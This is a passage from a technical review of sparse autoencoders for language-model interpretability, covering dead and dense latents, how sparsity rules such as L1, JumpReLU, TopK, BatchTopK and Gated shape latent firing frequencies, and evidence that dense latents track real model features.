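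A remedy that acts on latents after a fixed number of tokens without firing discourages frequencies below a certain level. Gao and colleagues point out that AuxK starts to train any latent that fires less than about once in 10 million tokens, which makes a frequency of 10⁻⁷ "in some sense the minimum density". The boundary is gradual, since if firings are independent, a latent is counted as dead 0.005% of the time at a frequency of 10⁻⁶, 37% at 10⁻⁷ and 90% at 10⁻⁸. They add that some latents could settle below the boundary because the weight on the AuxK loss, α, is small. The corresponding frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁷ for ghost gradients and about 10⁻⁸ for resampling, where it applies only until the last round.

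The single hump in Gao and colleagues' histograms does not show that TopK alone prevents a second one. The ultralow-density hump in the A/16 run of 2023 was near 10⁻⁷, where AuxK starts to act. Gao and colleagues' sample of 15 million tokens is also too small to measure frequencies much below that. Most nearly dead latents at 10⁻⁸ would not have fired in the sample, and AuxK would have been training them throughout. A fairer test would be a histogram of a TopK SAE trained without AuxK, counted over a billion tokens or more.

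Reviving latents also moves the main hump toward lower frequencies, because the same L0 is spread over more living latents. For an SAE on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and k = 32, going from 90% dead latents to none lowers the mean frequency of the living latents from about 0.00015 to 0.000015, even though the model and text haven't changed. Comparing this mean between two SAEs therefore requires knowing how many latents died in each.

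The 2025 penalty could add a hump to the histogram that is unrelated to the text. If a latent never helps the reconstruction, each token on which it doesn't fire pushes its pre-activation up by an amount proportional to λₚ, and each firing pushes it down by an average amount g, in the same units. These pushes balance when (1 − p)λₚ = pg, where p is the fraction of tokens on which the latent fires. For small p, this gives p ≈ λₚ/g. If g is 100,000 times λₚ, useless latents would gather near 10⁻⁵, among ordinary working ones. This model is rough, but researchers could look for such a hump by changing λₚ and checking whether any group of rare latents moves.

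Resampled latents should enter the histogram at the high-frequency end. With a bias of zero, a new latent fires on every input with a positive component along its direction, which can be a large share of all tokens. Training then has to make it more selective, so a histogram made soon after resampling would contain some latents whose high frequency is only temporary.

### Are revived latents interpretable and useful?

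Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents in the mostly interpretable high density cluster. It worked better than either leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights. Anthropic found that SAEs trained with ghost gradients performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of living latents. Both results suggest that many revived latents learn something useful, but they compare whole dictionaries. Interpretability scores for the revived latents alone would be more direct evidence.

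Latents that still fire can be almost useless, as many ultra-rare ones in Nanda's dictionary were. He suggested that A/1 might have had far fewer of them because his resampling was simpler and gave latents new random weights. His cut-off for rarity was also a hundred times higher, which exaggerates the difference. Anthropic's 2023 method produced another kind of waste at large widths, where some SAEs had many nearly identical latents.

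AuxK and ghost gradients both train dead latents on whatever the living ones failed to reconstruct, which may include noise as well as rare features. Gao and colleagues suspect that some of the activations have no structure, because their error curves appear to level off above zero. They also found that the error falls roughly as the dictionary width to the power −0.04 on random Gaussian data and −0.26 on GPT-2 small. Leaving aside the error that remains at any width, doubling the dictionary thus removes about 3% of the error on the Gaussian data and 16% on GPT-2 small. Fitting noise alone would not produce the larger reduction, so the additional latents must capture some real structure, though this does not show that each of them corresponds to a feature.

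### Has the model run out of features?

Templeton and colleagues argue that Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer has more features than the roughly 12 million latents that stayed alive, so a dead share of 65% doesn't mean the other latents had nothing left to represent. They looked for latents that specifically represent each London borough by giving the model the borough's name and checking the five most active latents. Even in their widest dictionary, they found such latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, although the model can list all of them and name dozens of streets in many.

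The evidence from the boroughs is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model can represent a place without a dedicated direction for it. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large non-capital cities and one for New York state would together identify New York City. The missing boroughs might be represented by similar combinations, in which case a wider dictionary would not necessarily find a latent for each.

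The experiments with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small are stronger evidence, because the runs used the same language model, width and k and differed only in their starting weights and auxiliary loss. The dead share fell from as much as 90% to a small fraction of that. A limit on the number of features in GPT-2 small cannot explain the 90%, unless most of the revived latents were useless. Gao and colleagues also report that dead latents made the reconstruction substantially worse, so the dictionary was missing structure that more live latents could have captured.

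A small share of dead latents is also a poor measure of how many features a model has. AuxK trains every silent latent to fit whatever reconstruction error remains, and some error remains even when the data is random numbers. In the extreme case Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, without finding any structure in the model.

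## How does the sparsity rule change the distribution?

The sparsity rule affects the whole histogram because it determines which activations count as firings, whereas remedies for dead latents mostly affect the low-frequency end. L1 and JumpReLU penalize firings in the loss, while TopK and BatchTopK limit their number. None of these rules directly sets how often an individual latent fires, but SAEs trained with different rules have different histograms even at the same L0.

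### What a firing costs

Suppose an activation contains a feature of strength c along a direction d of length one. The SAE has a latent for this direction, and no other latent overlaps with it. If the latent fires with strength f, the squared error left along d is (c − f)². Under L1, the latent therefore contributes

(c − f)² + λf

to the loss. This is smallest at f = c − λ/2 if c is above λ/2, and at f = 0 otherwise. The JumpReLU penalty is the same for a weak firing as for a strong one:

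(c − f)² + λ[f > 0]

Here the best strength for a firing latent is f = c, which gives a loss of λ. A silent latent gives a loss of c², so the latent should fire whenever c² exceeds λ.

L1 thus makes every firing too weak by λ/2, which researchers call shrinkage. Gao and colleagues tested for it by fixing which latents fire and then searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths rose on average in L1 SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. *AbsTopK* (2025) generalises the calculation, deriving ReLU from an L1 penalty and both JumpReLU and TopK from penalties on the number of firings.

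The two versions of λ have different units, so a fair comparison uses the same cutoff t for both rules, which means setting λ = 2t under L1 and λ = t² under JumpReLU. The table shows how much lower the loss is when the latent fires than when it doesn't.

| True strength c | Gain under L1, (c − t)² | Gain under JumpReLU, c² − t² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2t | 0.04t² | 0.44t² |
| 3t | 4t² | 8t² |
| 10t | 81t² | 99t² |

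A firing just above the cutoff is worth about one-eleventh as much under L1 as under JumpReLU, while very strong firings are worth nearly the same under both.

Frequency does not appear in either cutoff. If the feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, its average loss over the text is p times its loss on one of those tokens, whether the latent fires or not, so p cancels from the comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient that trains a JumpReLU threshold θ. For an isolated latent whose pre-activation equals c, it reduces to

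∂(average loss)/∂θ = (θ² − λ) q(θ)

where q(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. A rare latent has a smaller q and therefore a weaker gradient, but its threshold settles at √λ like any other.

Both penalties therefore discourage weak firings, not rare latents. Rare features are at a disadvantage for other reasons, mainly because features compete for a limited number of latents. A latent's total benefit is its average gain per firing multiplied by its frequency. If two features are equally strong but one occurs on 1% of tokens and the other on 0.001%, a latent for the common feature lowers the loss a thousand times as much. The rare feature would need to be roughly 32 times stronger to lower it equally. The training data also contains fewer examples of the rare feature to learn from.

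Gao and colleagues measured something close to this total benefit, which they call importance. It is the average of a latent's squared strength over all tokens. Log frequency was roughly Gaussian, but log importance looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

A penalty on each firing can favour rarer latents when they can replace combinations of more common ones and the dictionary has room for them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a blue square, which an SAE can represent with a "blue" latent and a "square" latent or with a single "blue square" latent. The single latent needs one firing instead of two. With three equally common colours and three equally common shapes, it would fire on a ninth of inputs, while the "blue" and "square" latents would each fire on a third.

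### Fixed slots under TopK

TopK doesn't penalize individual firings, but it allows each token the same number of them. Suppose k = 2 and each feature has its own latent. The first token contains one feature, with strength 3, and the second contains three, with strengths 4, 3.5 and 2. On the first token, the next-highest pre-activation is 0.1 and comes from interference.

| Rule | Firings on the first token | Firings on the second token | Feature dropped |
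|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3 and 0.1 | 4 and 3.5 | the one with strength 2 |
| BatchTopK | 3 | 4, 3.5 and 2 | none |

TopK has to fill its second slot on the first token and drop a feature on the second, which leaves a squared error of 4. BatchTopK keeps the four strongest activations in the whole batch. L0 is 2 in both cases. But if the text consisted of these two tokens in equal numbers, the latent for the weakest feature would never fire under TopK and would fire on half of all tokens under BatchTopK.

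The spare slot's effect on the histogram depends on which latents fill it on the first token. If the same latent always fills it, that latent will fire on half of all tokens. If a thousand latents fill it equally often, each one's firing frequency rises by only 0.05 percentage points. TopK therefore makes extra dense latents possible but does not guarantee them.

In principle, the spare slot could stay empty. Gao and colleagues apply a ReLU after TopK, so a latent with a negative pre-activation does not fire even if it ranks among the top k. They found that the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive for reasonable values of k, so slots seldom stay empty. A latent that fills a spare slot may still be useful, because it can reduce some of the reconstruction error that remains on real activations.

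TopK can also be described as a threshold that changes from token to token. Gao and colleagues note that the two are equivalent if the encoder has no bias. In the example, TopK's threshold is below 0.1 on the first token and between 2 and 3.5 on the second, so a latent needs a stronger activation to fire on a token with many features. BatchTopK's result corresponds to a single threshold for both tokens, anywhere between 0.1 and 2.

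The sparsity rule can lower the frequency of a dense latent as well as raise it. The two densest latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small track how far into the text a token is, and fire on about 40% and 35% of tokens. Their activations look as if they would continue to weaker values on more tokens, and Gao and colleagues think TopK probably cuts those off. They did not test this by counting how often the same latents fire with a fixed threshold.

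### BatchTopK's fixed threshold after training

During training, whether a BatchTopK latent fires depends on the other tokens in the batch. That would be awkward in use, since the same sentence could activate different latents in different company. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule after training:

1. Run the SAE on a number of batches under the BatchTopK rule.
2. In each batch, find the smallest activation that is still above zero.
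3. Average these values to get a threshold θ.
4. From then on, let a latent fire on any token where its pre-activation is above θ.

If three batches had smallest activations of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, the threshold would be 2.0. With the 4,096 tokens per batch that Bussmann and colleagues used and k = 32, each batch has 131,072 firings, so the cutoff should vary little between well-shuffled batches. With a fixed threshold, L0 is only approximately k and can change with the text. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) makes the same conversion, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also estimates a fixed threshold from the training statistics.

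A converted BatchTopK SAE works like a JumpReLU SAE in which every latent has the same threshold. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, but the earlier calculation gives a threshold of √λ for every isolated latent whose decoder column has length one. If latents did not overlap, the two rules should therefore produce the same firings at the same L0. Any difference between their histograms would have to come from overlap between latents or from training.

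Bussmann and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they plotted how many latents fire on each token rather than how often each latent fires. They found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 small and on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, so the two rules do not behave identically in practice.

Replacing a fixed number of firings per token with a threshold has little effect on reconstruction. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) compared these two ways of running an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, both at an L0 of 64. With the threshold, the share of variance explained fell from 0.858 to 0.851 for a TopK SAE and rose by 0.001 for a BatchTopK SAE. The frequencies of individual latents could still have changed.

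### How much L0 changes by itself

Histograms can differ because of L0 rather than the sparsity rule, so a comparison of sparsity rules has to account for L0. Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly give useful counts in *Comparing TopK and Gated SAEs to Standard SAEs* (2024), a short informal note from Anthropic.

| SAE | L0 | Latents above 1% of tokens | Latents above 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
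| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Even when the TopK rule stays the same, the number of very frequent latents grows faster than L0. Between the two TopK runs, L0 rises by a factor of 2.5, while the number of latents firing on more than 0.1% of tokens rises by a factor of 2.8 and the number firing on more than 1% rises by a factor of 4.8. In a third TopK run, with k = 100, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens.

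Gao and colleagues observed a more extreme version in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. As k approaches 768, an SAE can reconstruct activations by using a few hundred broad directions on nearly every token, much as principal component analysis does. To detect such solutions, they averaged the frequencies of the 768 densest latents. Many dense latents appeared from about k = 256, and especially at k = 512. In their narrowest dictionaries, which have 2,048 latents, high frequencies are unavoidable at k = 512 because the mean frequency is 512/2,048, or 25%.

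Matching L0 is easy with TopK and harder with a penalty. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small with the same sparsity penalty λ and widths from 768 to 98,304. Their L0 ranged from 35.2 to 43.9, so the sum of the latents' firing frequencies differed by up to 25%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked the closest L0 matches from a range of runs, and Bussmann and colleagues criticise them for comparing SAEs whose L0 values still differed significantly.

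Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a JumpReLU penalty that aims for a chosen L0, which they call T:

λ(‖f‖₀/T − 1)²

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of latents active on a token. On Gemma 2 9B, a larger Google model, it brought L0 close to the target with a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. As written, however, the formula applies to each token separately. It therefore rewards additional firings on tokens that have fewer than T, which could bring back some of TopK's slot-filling. Controlling L0 this way may change the histogram in other respects, though Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not report frequencies for these SAEs.

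### TopK, Gated and L1 at a similar L0

The Gated and L1 SAEs in Anthropic's table have nearly the same L0, so their histograms can be compared directly. Cunningham and Conerly write that both TopK and Gated SAEs have more dense latents than the L1 SAE. For the Gated SAE, this is true of latents with firing frequencies above 0.1%, where it has fourteen times as many, but not of those above 1%, where it has 8 and the L1 SAE has 13.

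Most of the L1 SAE's firings must come from rare latents. Its 13 most frequent latents can contribute at most 13 firings per token, and the other 347 that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens can contribute at most 3.5. At least 21 of its 38 firings per token therefore come from latents that fire on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, which requires at least 21,000 such latents.

If the TopK counts follow a power law between k = 20 and k = 50, a TopK SAE with the Gated SAE's L0 of 37 would have roughly 5,700 latents above 0.1% and 160 above 1%. The first count is close to the Gated SAE's 4,998, but the second is about twenty times the Gated SAE's count. L0 cannot explain the gap at 1%, since even the TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 has more latents above that cutoff than the Gated SAE does.

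Dead latents could explain part of the twentyfold difference. Cunningham and Conerly had not implemented an auxiliary loss like AuxK for their TopK runs, so those runs may have had more dead latents. The remaining latents would then fire more often, and more of them would cross any given cutoff. The comparison also assumes that the dictionaries had the same width. The difference would be large for dead latents and width alone to produce, but one run of the Gated rule is not enough to estimate how much the rule itself contributes.

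L1 latents may also have more false firings than TopK latents. Under L1, lowering a latent's bias removes false firings but also weakens the true ones, so some false firings are likely to remain. Gao and colleagues searched for simple token patterns that predict when a latent fires. At the same width and a similar L0, the patterns predicted more than 1.5 times as large a share of firings for TopK latents as for L1 latents, with only slightly more false predictions. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious firings. If so, a frequency from an L1 SAE may include more noise than the same frequency from a TopK SAE.

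### JumpReLU, TopK and Gated on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with 131,072 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, at several values of L0 for each rule. They counted firings over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 10 million tokens), excluding special tokens.

They plotted the share of frequent latents against fidelity, measured by how much the language model's prediction loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. At a given fidelity, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. With the cutoff at 1% of tokens, Gated SAEs had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when fidelity was high. JumpReLU SAEs had as many frequent latents as TopK SAEs or fewer at both cutoffs.

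JumpReLU reconstructs activations better than Gated at the same L0, so a Gated SAE needs a higher L0, meaning more latents firing per token, to reach the same fidelity. Those extra firings could explain why it has more latents above 1%. Its shortage of latents above 10% is more surprising given the higher L0, which would normally produce more of them.

Histograms for the three rules at an L0 of about 70 help separate the two effects. The JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have a small separate group of very frequent latents. The Gated SAE lacks this group but has more latents with frequencies between 1% and 10%, which form a shoulder on its histogram. L0 is nearly the same for all three, so it can't explain this difference in shape. Different distributions can have the same L0 because, for example, 40 latents that each fire on 20% of tokens add eight firings per token on average, as do 200 latents that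 each fire on 4%.

The share of dead latents may affect the shoulder. With the original Gated loss, about 40% of latents were dead at the middle layer, so for the same L0 the living ones fired about 1.7 times as often on average as they would if none were dead. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained Gated SAEs with a modified penalty that avoided this high dead share. Dead latents cannot easily explain why the Gated SAE has no group of latents with frequencies above 10%, though, because having fewer living latents should raise their frequencies.

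Even at the highest L0, fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, which is fewer than 79 latents in a dictionary of this width. These latents could account for a much larger share of the firings. For example, 70 latents with an average frequency of 20% would supply 14 firings per token, which is more than 14% of the total because L0 was below 100 in all of these SAEs.

TopK produces more very frequent latents than Gated in both Anthropic's table and the Gemma results. The results seem to differ in the range just below, where the Gated SAE on Gemma has a shoulder but the one in the table has only eight latents above 1%. This could be due to L0, which is 70 for the Gemma histogram and 37 for the Gated SAE in the table. The language models also differ, so we can't tell from these two sources whether L0 is the cause.

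### A possible reason for the missing group

The calculation for an isolated latent suggests why Gated SAEs might have fewer dense latents. In a Gated SAE, a latent fires when its gate value g is above zero. The loss includes λ times the positive gate values, plus the error of a second reconstruction that uses those values as strengths. For an isolated latent, these two terms are

(c − g)² + λg

which is the L1 loss with g in place of f. The latent therefore fires when c is above λ/2, as under L1, but its strength, which the SAE calculates separately, can still be the full c.

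The first table showed that firings just above the cutoff bring very little gain under L1. A latent that fires weakly on many tokens would then help much less in a Gated SAE than in a JumpReLU SAE with the same cutoff, and it might come to represent something else during training. The L1 and Gated SAEs in Anthropic's table both have few latents above 1%, which fits this explanation, but the explanation doesn't account for why the Gated SAE has so many more latents above 0.1%.

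This explanation is untested. It assumes that dense latents mostly fire weakly, which researchers could check by measuring how far the latents' activations lie above the threshold in JumpReLU SAEs. The assumption could be wrong if dense latents respond to something real on many tokens, because they may then fire strongly on most of those tokens.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also consider it plausible, though they do not test it, that Gated SAEs already reconstruct activations about as well as any SAE can without very frequent latents. JumpReLU's better fidelity would then depend partly on those latents, and a penalty that removed them would lower its fidelity to about that of Gated SAEs.

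### Training one dictionary for many values of k

Balagansky and colleagues changed the training loss instead of the activation function. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, ranks a token's active latents by strength and reconstructs the activation from the strongest one, then the strongest two, and so on up to k. The loss is the average error of all these reconstructions:

loss = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖²

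where x̂ⱼ uses the j strongest latents. A standard TopK SAE is trained only on the last of these errors, so a latent that always ranks near the bottom can still be useful.

Balagansky and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared frequencies at k = 128. The histogram for HierarchicalTopK leaned towards lower frequencies than those for the standard SAEs. L0 cannot explain the difference, because k and the width were the same, so the mean frequency was about 0.002 in every case. If most latents fire less often while the mean stays the same, others must fire more often, so the HierarchicalTopK loss probably makes frequencies more unequal. They suggest that the loss encourages latents to be the strongest on the tokens where they fire, but they don't test this separately.

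In a second experiment, Balagansky and colleagues changed k after training. They took SAEs trained with k = 128, ran them with k = 64 and k = 32, and counted the latents that fired less than once in 100,000 tokens. At k = 128, all the SAEs had similar numbers of these latents. As k fell, the number rose faster for TopK and BatchTopK than for HierarchicalTopK.

The weights stayed the same, so the change came entirely from lowering k, the number of latents allowed to fire on each token, from 128 to 32. This reduced latents' frequencies by different proportions. If every frequency had fallen to a quarter, only latents that started below 4 × 10⁻⁵ could have dropped below 10⁻⁵. But a latent that usually ranks between 33rd and 128th on a token loses almost all of its firings, even if it used to fire on 1% of tokens. A low frequency under TopK can therefore mean that a latent's feature is rare in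 the text, or that the feature is common but usually weaker than others on the same token.

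## Are the latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens real features?

Superposition works best when features are rare, so a latent that fires on a third of all tokens is surprising. Dense latents are a small part of most dictionaries, but they are often hard to interpret. When the research group EleutherAI scored explanations for more than 7,000 latents from two SAEs, latents with low-scoring explanations fired more often than those with high-scoring ones.

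Some researchers treat dense latents as failures of sparsity and add a penalty to remove them. Others think these latents reflect something the model represents on many tokens, so removing them makes the dictionary a worse description of the model. Senthooran Rajamanoharan is an author of the main 2025 work on each side.

### A penalty on high frequencies

In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an L0 penalty controls only the mean of the frequency histogram and not its spread. In a part of the update titled *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, they add a term that grows with the square of each frequency. Up to constants, the penalty has the form

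S = Σᵢ pᵢ + (1/p₀) Σᵢ pᵢ²

where each pᵢ is an estimate from the current batch and p₀ is the frequency at which a latent's two terms are equal. With p₀ at 10%, 40 latents that each fire on 20% of tokens cost 24 and 200 that each fire on 4% cost 11.2, although both groups add 8 to L0.

The new term also makes the threshold of an isolated latent, which is otherwise √λ, depend on the latent's frequency:

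θᵢ = √(λ(1 + 2pᵢ/p₀))

With p₀ again at 10%, the threshold rises by 1% for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens and triples for one that fires on 40%. As the dense latent then fires less, its threshold falls partway back.

Smith and colleagues also considered using the squared term alone. For a fixed L0, that penalty is smallest when all latents fire equally often, so it would remove rare latents as well as dense ones. Keeping the linear term avoids this.

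They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and chose p₀ to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. The penalty largely eliminated these dense latents without noticeably changing the shape of the rest of the histogram. Reconstruction at the same L0 was slightly worse than with ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

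### Did the penalty make the dictionary more interpretable?

To score a latent, Smith and colleagues had a language model write an explanation from example texts and then use it to predict how strongly the latent fires on other texts. Researchers usually average such scores over all latents equally, which gives dense latents almost no influence. Smith and colleagues therefore also weighted each score sᵢ by frequency:

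weighted score = Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

In a dictionary of 131,072 latents with an L0 of 100, a latent that fires on 20% of tokens gets 1/500 of the total weight if latents are weighted by how often they fire, compared with 1/131,072 if they are weighted equally.

The equal-weight averages showed no clear pattern. SAEs with the new penalty tended to beat ordinary JumpReLU SAEs on the weighted score, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. Beyond a certain L0, the SAEs with the new penalty became more interpretable as L0 rose, while the other kinds became less interpretable. Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

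They worry that the penalty may simply split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as obscure. The weighted score partly checks for this. If one latent that fires on 20% of tokens becomes five that each fire on 4%, all with the same score as the original, the weighted average does not change. So if the average improves, either the new latents are easier to explain than the original or other latents have improved too.

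Splitting a dense latent into pieces that are easier to explain could still make the dictionary a worse description of the model. Suppose the model tracks how far it is into a text with one continuous variable. A latent that fires only between positions 200 and 300 would be easy to explain, but the model would have no separate feature for that range. A reader of the post similarly suggested that dense latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace, and that splitting them could raise the scores while moving the dictionary away from the model's features.

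The researchers agreed that something like this was plausible and said they were sharing an idea, not claiming a better method. One of them added that improvised training methods often work well in machine learning when the evaluation measures the right thing. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores measure the right thing, and the evidence on what dense latents respond to partly supports that doubt.

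### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, asked whether SAE training would produce dense latents from any activations or only from particular parts of them. They worked on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer:

1. Train a TopK SAE on a billion tokens and find its dense latents.
2. Find the subspace that these latents span, and set the part of every activation that lies in it to zero.
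3. Train a new SAE on what remains.
4. For comparison, repeat steps 2 and 3 with an equal number of latents that are not dense.

If U is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the new SAE is trained on

x′ = x − UUᵀx

Sun and colleagues trained SAEs at widths of 16,384 and 32,768, and at both widths the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned virtually no dense latents, while the comparison SAE still learned many. More training doesn't seem to remove dense latents, because their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps in these runs and then stayed stable.

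This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something specific in the activations, and don't arise just because a TopK SAE has spare slots to fill. The SAE has the same k slots to fill on each token before and after the removal. If spare slots were enough to create dense latents, the retrained SAE should have made new ones from whatever was left, but it didn't.

The comparison is imperfect because it matches the number of latents removed but not the amount of variation removed. Directions that an SAE uses on a third of tokens probably account for more of the variation in activations than directions it uses on one token in a thousand. A stricter control would remove directions that account for as much variation as the dense subspace does. The experiment also covers only the last layer, and the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B have more dense latents than the middle layers.

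### From a subspace to a feature

Even with a perfect control, the experiment could not show that each dense latent is a unit of the model. The matrix UUᵀ depends only on the subspace, so any directions that span the same subspace would give the same x′ and result. For example, if the model has two dense features at right angles and the SAE's latents lie at 45 degrees to both, removing the latents' subspace also removes the features.

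There is some evidence that SAEs learn rotated versions of the true dense directions. An earlier workshop abstract by Sun and others, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds agree on the dense subspace but not on the individual dense latents. Sun and colleagues accept this point in their full paper. Dense latents fire together so often that mixtures of the true directions also reconstruct the activations, and sparsity does little to favor the true ones. The same problem affects latents that aren't dense. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that latents which rarely recur between seeds also span a reproducible subspace, and those latents fire on only 0.18% of tokens on average.

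The subspace might not contain a dense feature at all. Suppose 1,000 independent features are each present on 0.05% of tokens, and their directions all share a small common component. At least one of them is present on

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

of tokens. A latent along the common component could therefore fire on 39% of tokens even though every underlying feature is rare. Removing that component would stop the latent from forming again, just as in the experiment. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy aggregates of this kind, and say that telling them apart from true dense features remains an open problem.

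Another group of dense latents points in nearly the same direction as the SAE's offset b. This may be because the latents correct b on tokens where it is too large or too small, but Sun and colleagues don't test that. If so, the latents' frequency would depend partly on the value of b that the SAE learned.

### Two latents for one line

Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, whose encoder rows point in nearly opposite directions, as do their decoder columns. A latent's value is never negative, so an SAE needs such a pair to represent a variable that can be positive or negative, with one latent for each sign.

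To find these pairs, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ [cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)]

where e is an encoder row and d a decoder column. For a perfect pair both cosines are −1, so the score is 1. Two duplicate latents would also score 1, but the researchers checked and found no such duplicates. Most dense latents, and especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. High scores also went with high frequency in GPT-2 small, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

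When two latents cover opposite ends of one variable, how often each fires is a poor guide to how often the model uses that variable. Suppose a variable v is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One latent fires when v is above a threshold θ, and the other fires when v is below −θ.

| Case | Positive latent fires on | Negative latent fires on |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
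| θ = 1.3 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| θ = 0.5, mean of v raised to 0.5 | 50% | 16% |

The variable has a value on every token in all three cases, but no latent fires on every token. In the second case, neither latent counts as dense. A different offset b in the SAE moves the zero point of the line, so the third case could arise without any change in the model. A histogram therefore shows one such variable as two latents, whose positions depend on the SAE's threshold and offset as well as on the model.

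The two latents in the pair never fire on the same token, so together they add at most 1 to L0, but a count of dense latents can be twice the number of lines they cover. Pairing also affects the removal experiment, because 100 dense latents that form 50 pairs span only about 50 dimensions, while 100 unrelated latents span about 100. The comparison SAE probably lost more dimensions than the other SAE and still learned dense latents, which makes the result more convincing in that respect.

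Gao and colleagues found two position latents in GPT-2 small that look like such a pair, because one fires more strongly later in the text and the other earlier. They fire on about 40% and 35% of tokens, and together they could represent a single position variable, with a gap in the middle where neither is strong enough to be in the top k. The next densest are the first-position latent, at about 30%, and two latents related to repetition, at about 20% each. Several of Gao and colleagues' SAEs had these same latents, which suggests that SAEs sometimes learn the same directions within a dense subspace, although the workshop abstract reports that they generally don't.

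### What dense latents respond to

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. Sun and colleagues sorted its dense latents for Gemma 2 2B into six kinds, using one automatic test for each kind.

| Kind | Test |
|---|---|
| Position | Correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the start of the text, the last newline or the last full stop |
| Context binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the expected direction |
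| Entropy regulation | More than 0.2 of the encoder row's length lies in ten directions that barely affect the output directly |
| Next token's initial letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Part of speech | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
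| First principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the activations' main axis of variation |

The position latents are among the easiest to accept as real. Predicting a full stop requires information about position in the sentence, which is relevant at every token. Latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. One paragraph latent did not respond when the researchers inserted extra newlines for formatting, so it seems to follow real paragraph breaks.

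The entropy latents affect the model's predictions less directly. The model turns its final activation vector into predictions by rescaling the vector to a standard length and multiplying it by a matrix. Some directions have almost no effect on the result of the multiplication but still add to the vector's length. A large value along one of them makes the rescaling shrink the rest of the vector, which leaves the model less certain about the next token. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one antipodal pair, the predictions became more certain, which fits this explanation. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed.

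That is direct evidence that the model uses this pair. Removing some of the other latents that pass the test had a negligible effect on certainty, so the evidence does not extend to all of them. Latents that pass the test make up 40% of the dense latents at layer 25, so much of the classification depends on a latent's direction rather than a demonstrated function.

The initial-letter latents are dense only at the final layer, where 21 of them make up another 20% of the dense latents. One latent for the letter T fires on 16% of tokens, one for M on 15% and one for U on 11%. Sun and colleagues list seven examples, each for a different letter, whose frequencies add up to 99%. If each fired only when the next token started with its letter, only 1% of tokens would be left for the other 19 letters. So the latents must also fire on many tokens where the next token starts with something else, perhaps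 because the letter is one of several possibilities or because the latent suppresses it.

*Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025) had reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variation in the activations. In the larger study, one antipodal pair consistently covered most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents had little of their length in the span of the top five components. Changing the SAE's width or L0 neither removed the latents aligned with the first component nor added many more. Most dense latents therefore do more than reconstruct the few largest axes of variation.

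### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

Context-binding latents in the middle layers fire on long stretches of text, but on different subjects in different documents. One latent in layer 13 fires on passages about children's mental health in one text and on a restaurant chain's promotions in another. Its antipodal partner fires on mentions of a podcast in the first text and on financial figures in the second. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may use such a direction to track which of a text's main subjects is currently active.

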